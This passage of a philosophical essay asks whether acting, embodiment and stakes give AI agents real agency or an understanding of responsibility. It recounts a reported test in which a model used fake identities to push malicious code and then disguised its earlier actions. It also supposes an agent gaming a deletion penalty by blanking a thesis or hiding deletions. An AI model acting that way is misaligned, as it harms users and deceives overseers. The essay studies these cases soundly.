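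Silver and Sutton complain that little or nothing carries over from one conversation or task to the next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the underlying model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers can give an agent notes too, and a reader's comment on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that a whole system could learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. Reliable notes may be all an agent needs to answer a complaint about last Tuesday. Sutton would still want the lesson to go into the weights, where it could affect what the agent does in situations the notes don't cover.

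### Whether acting or seeing changes what a model knows

Two copies of a language model could be trained to control a character in a small text-based world of rooms, one by trial and error and the other only by imitating recordings of competent play. If the first copy were better at finding things and opening doors, acting might seem to have taught it something that watching could not.

Comparing a model that practises with one trained on recordings of competent play would resemble the mittens experiment, in which infants who acted learned more than infants who watched, and would have a similar weakness. The model that practises gets data on the results of its own mistakes, which the recordings hardly contain. That extra information, rather than acting itself, could explain the advantage.

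Training on images seems to affect how models use their knowledge more than what they know. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reports this for knowledge of categories, such as that a spaniel is a dog. Better use of existing knowledge would also help with responsibility, because models can often describe a harm when asked but don't mention it otherwise. It is unclear whether the benefit of training on images extends from categories to harms. The effect of images on word ratings was mixed.

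*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) sets out the prediction that if perceiving and acting each gave words a different kind of meaning, models trained on text, images and action would organise concepts in incompatible ways. It cites evidence against part of this prediction: models trained on text and models trained on captioned images arrive at functionally similar concepts. It argues that finding the same for action would be the strongest evidence yet that the core of meaning doesn't depend on how a system learned it. But two systems could both place "drop" near "spill" and far from "sing" even if only one of them slows down when carrying soup, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that both can use the concept to guide action.

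### A robot that learns from its own attempts

π*0.6, a robot model from November 2025, belongs to a family of vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the first of the family, π0, combined a model trained on images and text with an "action expert", a second network that generates the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a short stretch of motion. π0's training data included about 10,000 hours of the developer's own recordings from seven robot hardware setups. A later version, π0.5, added data from about 100 homes.

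Up to this point the robot has a body but hardly any experience of its own. It has learned to reproduce demonstrations, much as a language model learns to continue other people's sentences. π*0.6 adds reinforcement learning based on the advantage of each action, which is roughly

advantage = expected success after the action − expected success before it.

If the estimated chance of clearing a table falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the gripper closes on the rim of a cup, the advantage is −0.6. The model learns which movements go with good and bad advantages, and when it is used, it receives a signal to produce the good ones. Because each movement has its own estimate, this method also eases the credit assignment problem. Sutton describes the same idea in chess, where capturing a piece raises a player's estimate of winning and so rewards the capture long before the game ends.

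A body that stays the same from task to task may also help a system apply what it has learned. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, discusses a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout but struggled when the paddle was moved a little higher on the screen. People adapted quickly, and Miller suggests this was partly because they were still using the same hands and eyes.

It is less clear that robot training changes what a model understands by words. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) says that data without actions mainly support understanding of the scene, while recordings of actions teach control. In *EmbodiedMidtrain*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2026) improved robots' performance by first training the underlying vision-language model further on selected images and text. The selection favoured spatial reasoning over tasks centred on text, so ordinary language data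 seem to prepare a model poorly for physical movement. Robot training can also interfere with what the vision-language model already knows, so a version called π0.5-KI partly shields that model from the action expert during training.

*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) asks whether actions provide extra grounding for verbs. It notes that developers train robot models to match positions and movements in physical space, which doesn't require the models to group movements as language does. Setting a vase down hard and dropping it from just above the table may involve nearly the same motion, but an owner who finds the vase cracked will want to know whether it was set down or dropped. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that a model needed only modest training to connect instructions with movements, and that longer training led it to memorise particular movements. A robot could therefore get better at handling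 vases without learning anything about carelessness.

These studies of images and robots measure success at tasks, knowledge of categories, and how models represent words and movements, but none tests whether practice changes a model's judgements of agency or fault. A direct test would let one copy of a model practise in a sandbox and train a second copy on the first copy's logs, including its failures. Researchers would then ask both copies who was at fault in new stories about shared computers. If only the copy that practised improved, acting would have added something that the information in the logs did not.

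### Why sensors and motors may not be enough

Miller thinks that agents must be able to sense and manipulate their environment, and that existing robot parts could make this possible for AI systems. Enactivists require more, because they think agency begins with a living thing's efforts to sustain itself, and a machine with cameras and arms may have nothing to sustain.

Barandiaran and Almendros assess ChatGPT against three conditions for agency. Individuality means the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. Normativity means some things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to continue. Interactional asymmetry means the system is the source of its interactions with the world. When a nurse turns a hospital patient over, for example, the patient benefits but the nurse is the one acting. They conclude that ChatGPT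 fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third.

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) treat language as something people do together. They name embodiment, participation and precariousness as features of human language that models lack. Participation involves jointly steering a conversation and repairing it when it goes wrong. They cite a finding that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds. Precariousness means that the speaker has something to lose. For example, people on social media write "unalive" for "dead" to get past automatic filters and continue a conversation that matters to them.

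Applied to newer systems, the six conditions give roughly these results.

| Condition | Tool-using agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Software and its operators decide where the agent begins and ends | Its body has a boundary, but people build, charge and repair it |
| Normativity | Developers choose the goals and rewards | The same |
| Interactional asymmetry | Partly met, since it chooses its own steps towards a given task | Partly met, with control over its movements as well |
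| Embodiment | No bodily experience to share with a user | It senses and moves, but has no hunger or fatigue |
| Participation | It can answer objections, usually within one session | It can also take part in physical tasks |
| Precariousness | Failure threatens nothing that it maintains | It can break, but does not continually rebuild itself |

The verdict on ChatGPT is most out of date on interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros described ChatGPT as reacting to prompts, though they allowed that tools and memory make it less passive. Fourie recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created fake identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.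 Although people had set the goal, it is difficult to describe this behavior as merely reacting.

Some of the evidence on normativity is also out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it, but Patel describes models noticing their mistakes unprompted in the middle of a calculation. Their deeper point still holds, because the standard for what counts as a mistake still comes from training. Their theory offers another way to meet the condition, in which a network of habits plays the part that metabolism plays in a bacterium. For example, a person who thinks of herself as a philosopher acts in ways that keep her one. An agent whose actions continually changed its own weights might develop something similar, but one whose weights stay fixed in use can't do so through its weights.

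### An agent that loses points for deleting files

Functionalists deny that any of this requires a living body. They define a mental state by its role in connecting a system's inputs, its other states and its behaviour. Fourie summarises a compatible definition by the philosopher Christian List, in which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List thinks electronic hardware can meet this definition. On this view, an agent that acts only through software can still have real effects, such as destroying a thesis by deleting the only copy.

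Suppose developers deduct a point from an agent whenever a file that was in a user's folder at the start is missing at the end. The agent might replace the student's thesis with a blank document of the same name, which the rule doesn't penalize. Miller describes a similar failure, in which a program that was supposed to race boats drove in circles to collect bonuses. Or the agent might refuse to delete an old draft when the student asks. In either case it has learned about the penalty and very little about the student. If it keeps backups, asks before overwriting, deletes the draft on request, and does the same with photographs or bank records that were not in its training, a functionalist has good reason to say that it represents other people's losses and acts to prevent them.

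An enactivist can accept all these observations and still say that the agent does not understand what it is avoiding. The penalty is a number in the developers' formula. The agent doesn't suffer from it or struggle against it, and the change in its weights is something that happens to it. Birhane and McGann say a model feels no guilt or responsibility for what it produces.

The developers could give the agent something to lose. They might make it earn credit to keep running and take credit away for each deletion. It would then have a rough equivalent of precariousness, although enactivists could object that people had imposed the arrangement from outside. But the agent would mainly learn that deletions are dangerous for itself. It would have a reason to hide them, and no better idea of what the student had lost. Having a stake encourages prudence, which is different from understanding responsibility.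 A woman who leaves her job tomorrow and will never hear about the files she deletes today has no such stake, but she can still see why she shouldn't delete them.

Participation, in which an AI agent hears from the people its actions affect, seems more promising than a fixed penalty. A rule that deducts one point for a missing file treats a shopping list and a thesis alike. A student whose thesis the agent deleted can explain that it was a year's work, that she never agreed to the deletion, and that an apology is no use without the backup. Silver and Sutton would count her complaint as part of the agent's experience, because it results from the agent's action. But the complaint adds only a textual explanation to the lost point.
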